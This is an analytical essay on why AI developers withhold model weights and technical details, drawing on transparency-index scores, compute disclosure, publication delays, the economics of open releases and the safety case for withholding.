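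Stanford HAI counted two notable European models in 2025, one French and one British. Counting Google DeepMind's work as British would make Europe look much stronger. European companies also supply equipment and materials for making advanced chips, and American chip designers depend on some of these companies.

Russia is not among the seven countries and territories in Stanford HAI's chart of notable models for 2025, and no Russian firm appears in its selection of leading developers on Arena. Yandex's Alice AI Foundation does well on Russian facts and law, but Yandex compared it with small and medium-sized models. By Sber's own figures, its flagship is more than a year behind Chinese open-weight models at repairing software. Those models are months behind the best closed ones, so Russia is probably well over a year behind the frontier at this kind of work, though the lags come from different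 tests and do not add up exactly. The United States and China have received about 82% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, leaving 18% for Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and everyone else. Sanctions have largely cut Russia off from buying AI compute legally.

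## Why firms withhold models: competition, safety, cost and copying

After 2022, the leading American laboratories stopped describing how they build their models. Competition explains this fairly well, but it explains much less about whether firms release their weights. OpenAI and Google already kept their best weights private before ChatGPT appeared, and pressure from Chinese firms has since pushed some developers to release theirs.

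### Access to weights since 2022

The weights of strong models are easier to get than they were in 2022. The largest models the public could download that summer, BLOOM and YaLM 100B, were far behind the best closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro now trails the best closed models by about three months on one measure. Mozilla pointed out that in the Artificial Analysis ranking of 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

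Stanford HAI found that API-only releases have increased steadily since 2020 and made up nearly half of notable models by 2025. But releasing a model through an API can make it more open if outsiders would otherwise have no access, as was the case with DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

The release of training code has declined more clearly. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as came with none. By 2023 most came with none, and the gap has widened since. This decline also began before ChatGPT was released.

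### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic evidence on disclosure is an index that researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published three times. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores developers on how much they tell the public about building and distributing their models, with one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators they meet. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. Only one of the 100 covers whether the weights are public, so the index almost entirely measures disclosure.

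Two members of the team independently score every answer. In 2025 they agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies can then challenge their scores or supply more information, which in 2025 raised the average score by almost ten points.

The average score was 37 in October 2023. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reported that it rose to 58 in May 2024, with gains in all three parts of the index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that it had fallen to 41. The table shows selected companies.

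| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

These averages are a poor guide to the trend because the test kept changing. In 2024 the team asked companies to write their own reports, and in doing so many disclosed information that had not been public. In 2025 the team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged. It also assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three scored below the average.

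Six companies appear in all three editions: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Israeli firm AI21 Labs. Their average score was 36 in 2023 and 43 in 2025. Amazon and AI21 Labs, which started from very low scores, account for the increase. The average for the other four fell from 45 to 38 because Meta and OpenAI scored lower than in 2023, while Anthropic and Google scored higher.

Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 partly because of a change in who prepared its report. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and the reports that the team had to compile from public sources scored about half as much as those that companies wrote. Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports in both years, so their declines are more convincing.

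Some of the declines in disclosure are easy to verify. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. Meta disclosed both the type and the number of chips in 2024, but only the type and the total chip hours in 2025. It published no technical report for Llama 4. Even AI21 Labs, whose total score rose from 25 to 66 over the two years, stopped disclosing its training compute and the size of its dataset.

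Companies are most secretive about what goes into their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the index's 34 points for disclosing this in 2025, and Mistral earned none. The index began seven months after OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which had already withheld the model's size, data and compute, so its scores don't cover what the leading firms disclosed before ChatGPT. The best way to judge that earlier disclosure is still to compare the GPT-3 and GPT-4 papers.

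The 2025 results also show that releasing weights is a poor guide to how much a company discloses. The five companies with open-weight flagships averaged 50 points, and the eight with closed ones averaged 35. But IBM and AI21 Labs accounted for that whole lead, since the other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, scored 72 without releasing its flagship's weights.

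### Undisclosed training compute

Of the companies in the 2025 index, only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final training run. Our World in Data counted 1,102 notable models since 1950 in Epoch AI's database, and about half have neither a reported nor an estimated figure for training compute. Many of these are the newest leading models. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, looked at a timeline of leading models and found that developers had not reported the compute for any of them, and that almost none of those from the past year had an outside estimate.

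The highest estimate in the database is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. That is about 3,000 times the figure OpenAI published for GPT-3. Estimates of this kind can be wrong by a factor of 30, so the true multiple could be from about 100 to 90,000.

Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, explains why compute figures matter to people who will never train a model. AI can improve because developers use more compute or because they find better methods. Chip factories, power plants and grid connections take years to build, which limits how fast compute can grow, while few such limits apply to finding better methods. Without compute figures, outsiders cannot tell how much each has contributed, so they have little basis for predicting whether progress will slow.

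Developers already have the figures, which Ritchie says they need for reports to regulators, so publishing them would take almost no staff time. Google gave Wan and colleagues a different reason for withholding them, arguing that a compute figure, combined with the number of parameters and a summary of the data, could help competitors work out its approach. This is partly right, because anyone who knows two of compute, parameters and training tokens can calculate the third. But the argument only supports withholding two of them, and Google withholds all three.

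### DeepMind's delayed papers

In April 2025, the Financial Times first reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting and six-month delays for research publications. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), an Investing.com summary, adds that researchers needed several approvals before they could publish. Many other outlets repeated the Financial Times's reporting without independently confirming it.

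Google's six-month delay in publishing research fits a commercial motive. Since GPT-4, no model has led the Epoch Capabilities Index for much more than three months, so the delay covers most of the time in which a discovery would give Google an advantage. A laboratory worried that a result was dangerous would have no obvious reason to publish it after a fixed period.

Researchers said that DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models as well as work that made Google's own look bad, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Competition explains the decision about OpenAI less well, because publishing a rival's faults would normally help Google. Google may have wanted to avoid retaliation, or to give OpenAI time to repair a security flaw.

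The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European start-up, warned that DeepMind's research restrictions would stifle innovation (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). That is plausible, since DeepMind's Chinchilla paper saved its competitors hundreds of experiments. However, Chinese laboratories were publishing detailed papers by then, so engineers could also learn from those.

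### Five explanations and their predictions

Firms and observers have given five main reasons for secrecy. They would lead a firm to hide different things.

| Reason | What the firm would withhold | What it could safely publish |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a lead | Its best weights, new methods, model sizes and compute | Anything rivals already know |
| Preventing misuse | Weights of models with dangerous abilities | Model sizes, safety tests, and weights no more dangerous than those already public |
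| Recovering training costs | Weights of any model it sells access to | Methods, and weights of models it no longer needs to sell |
| Avoiding lawsuits over data | The sources of its training text | Weights, methods and the number of training tokens |
| Preventing distillation | Full reasoning, and access for suspicious customers | Architecture, model sizes and compute |

Legal risk explains why almost all firms, including those that give away their weights, are silent about their training data. Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. In 2025, companies earned an average of 15% of the points on the indicators about the properties of the data, and only IBM named the sources it had licensed. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues expected this to improve later scores, since firms that don't comply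 could face penalties from August 2026.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclose how many tokens they train their models on but not the sources of the data, as a firm worried about lawsuits would. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the number as well. Fear of lawsuits cannot explain this, because the number does not reveal whose books were in the training data. It does help rivals work out how the developer trained the model, so competition can explain why these firms withhold it.

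A concern about misuse would explain why firms keep dangerous weights private, but it should also lead them to publish their safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more than most about risks and safeguards in 2025. However, while 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, only four had evaluated the risks before release and reported the results at launch.

Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and that OpenAI had published the model card for its Deep Research tool weeks late. Both companies had promised governments such reports. The delays are more likely to have come from haste, which competition encourages, than from concern about safety, since they did not protect anyone from misuse.

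Distillation explains a narrower set of decisions. It copies a model using only the model's answers, so it works on any model that a firm sells through an API, however well the firm guards the weights. This gives developers a reason to hide a model's full reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, and to look for networks of false accounts, but not to hide the number of parameters.

In their own statements, the firms mostly cite competition. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary and that it kept this private "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". This standard legal phrase may conceal other reasons, but Anthropic did not give safety as its general explanation, even though it presents itself as the most safety-minded of the large developers.

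### What openness costs the developer

Even a firm with no competitors would keep its weights private if it wanted customers to pay for access. Recovering costs is therefore a different motive from protecting a lead, though firms often have both.

Epoch AI has studied how much a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. Zhang Yaqi summarised its findings for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* (张). On 26 August 2026, Zhipu put a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, on the OpenRouter service at half price and released the weights the same day. Other companies were offering the model within hours. A day later 12 companies offered it, and by 15 September 26 did, eight of them for less than Zhipu charged.

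In those 20 days, Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%, even though total use of the model grew by 17%. Compared with the start, Zhipu's own traffic was

(0.22 × 1.17) / 0.88 ≈ 0.29,

a fall of about 70%. OpenRouter makes it very easy to switch supplier, so a firm with long contracts would lose customers more slowly. But the effect is not limited to one model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models.

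If releasing a model's weights cost any developer 70% of its income from that model, a start-up with sales of $1 billion a year would lose $700 million. Anthropic, whose sales were running at about $65 billion a year in September, would lose more than $45 billion. The 70% figure is only illustrative, but at any given percentage, a firm with more revenue loses more by releasing its weights.

The economic argument is that leading firms gain more from secrecy and followers gain more from openness. Free weights bring an unknown firm attention, job applicants and programmers who improve its software, all of which Anthropic and OpenAI already have. A leading laboratory also gives away more by publishing its methods, because every firm behind it can use them, while the leader would learn little from a follower's paper.

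IBM, the most transparent company in the index, fits this argument. It disclosed that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million, including $2 million for the final training run. Few rivals would change their plans after learning how IBM built such a small model. IBM also advertises its models as trustworthy and sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying, so competition for these customers encourages disclosure.

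Falling prices also affect when firms release weights. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A developer therefore has little time to recover a model's cost, after which the weights are worth much less to it. This gives firms a reason to sell access to a model before publishing its weights. Zhipu waited three weeks before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, and the version of Muse Spark that Meta opened was apparently not the newest.

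Some developers are trying to get paid for weights they have already released. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to negotiate a separate agreement. Zhang Yaqi cites a Reuters report that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from offering K3. Dina (2026) reported in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* that Goldman Sachs thought other Chinese laboratories might also charge cloud companies. It is unclear how enforceable such terms are, because courts have not settled whether anyone owns the copyright in a model's weights.

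### Giving a product away to weaken those who sell it

A firm can also use free weights against its competitors. Once a good model is free, anyone with enough chips can sell access to it, and the price drops towards the cost of running it. This reduces the profits of companies that rely on selling access to models. The firm that gave the model away may gain if a cheaper model increases demand for what it sells. For example, Alibaba rents out computing power, and Meta sells advertising next to posts that AI can help people create.

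The strategy works only if the free model is good enough to replace the paid one and the firm earns its money elsewhere. Meta met the second condition until it began selling access to its own models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu do not meet it, because selling access is a large part of their business. Harming American rivals this way would also harm their own sales.

Revenue totals so far show little sign that Chinese open models are taking business from closed American firms, though an investor interviewed by Yicai thought they might take market share and future revenue. In September OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $105 billion, while six leading Chinese firms had about $11 billion. The firms most clearly hurt by free weights have been those that publish them. Zhipu, for example, kept about 25% of its API revenue as gross profit in the first half of 2026.

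DeepSeek is the exception, with an estimated gross margin of 70 to 80% on its V4 models. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to efficient software and to DeepSeek's use of more than 70% of its computing power for training. A firm that uses few of its chips to serve customers has less business to lose when other companies offer its models.

### The competitive account against the cases

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, when it had no product to protect, which is the best evidence that safety can be a real motive. A year later, the first reason it gave for keeping GPT-3 private was money. Almost nobody else was selling a comparable model, so the aim was more to pay for research than to beat rivals. DeepMind kept Chinchilla's weights private but published the results that competitors most needed. All three decisions came before ChatGPT, so they don't fit the claim that competition after its release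 caused firms to withhold weights.

The claim does fit the change in what firms disclosed. Google restricted its papers and OpenAI stopped publishing model sizes within four months of ChatGPT's launch, and people at both companies named competitors as the reason. The models had not become so much more dangerous in that time that publishing their size posed a threat.

Meta's releases broadly match the economic argument. It gave weights away while it was behind and sold no access. In April 2026, as it moved towards selling access, it closed its flagship, Muse Spark, and in October it released the weights of a model weaker than its best. But Meta was not the leader in April, so its move towards selling access explains the closure better than its rank does. By the same economic argument, Meta should have disclosed more as Llama 4 fell behind, but its transparency score fell. Copyright lawsuits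 and a rushed launch are possible reasons.

Alibaba also seems to have been protecting revenue. Its cloud business lets it profit from free models, yet it kept Qwen4-Max closed while releasing many weaker models openly. Qwen4-Max was not clearly ahead of Moonshot's open Kimi K3.1, so Alibaba had no obvious technical lead to protect.

DeepSeek and Moonshot are the strongest counterexamples to the view that firms withhold models because of competition. DeepSeek published R1's weights and method when R1 was about as good at mathematics as the best model on sale. Moonshot released K3 when only two models scored higher. Even if both firms still trail OpenAI and Anthropic, they also compete with Alibaba and Zhipu, which can use everything they publish. If rivalry alone explained withholding, we would expect DeepSeek and Moonshot to keep some of their work secret from these rivals.

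Mistral kept its Medium 3 model closed in 2025 and disclosed very little about it, though the company was well behind the frontier and had released the weights of earlier models. This suggests that firms behind the frontier don't always gain from openness. A firm that needs revenue soon may prefer modest sales from a closed model to a large audience that uses it for free.

Competition has also made some firms more open. Baidu began releasing weights after DeepSeek showed how quickly a free model could spread, and OpenAI released gpt-oss seven months after DeepSeek's R1. How a firm responds to competition depends on whether it has more to lose from being copied or from being ignored.

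### The safety argument for withholding weights

The best safety argument for withholding a model's weights is that a firm cannot undo their release. When nobody knows what a new model will enable people to do, it makes sense to wait, because the firm can still publish the weights later if the model proves harmless.

In a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on several versions of a widely used web browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Zhipu, the model's developer, cannot cut off someone who uses a downloaded copy for such attacks.

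The strongest objection to withholding models for safety is that one firm's caution only delays the danger. The risk from a release depends on how much it adds to what criminals can already download. If GLM-5.3 is public, withholding a weaker American model protects nobody, and it leaves researchers and small companies dependent on a few firms for access. By this standard, safety can justify withholding only models with more dangerous abilities than the best open ones. Those are usually also the models that earn the most, so it is hard to infer a firm's motives from its decision to withhold them.

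Safety and competition are weaker reasons to withhold an old model than a new one. OpenAI released no large language model's weights in the almost six years between GPT-2 and gpt-oss. From July 2024 anyone could download Llama 3.1, which is far more capable than GPT-3, so releasing GPT-3's weights would have added very little risk, and the weights would have had little commercial value. OpenAI may have worried that people would search the model for copyrighted text, or it may have seen nothing to gain from releasing it.

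Delaying a model's release can still be useful if someone uses the time to prepare. Anthropic gave selected American organisations access to Mythos months before comparable weights were likely to appear, and a software company can repair many faults in that time. The same head start helps much less against biological weapons, because human bodies cannot be patched like software. Preventing that kind of misuse would mean keeping certain weights private for years in every country that can produce them. No single firm can achieve this, and China's draft export rules are not designed to, since they would grant licences for open releases automatically.
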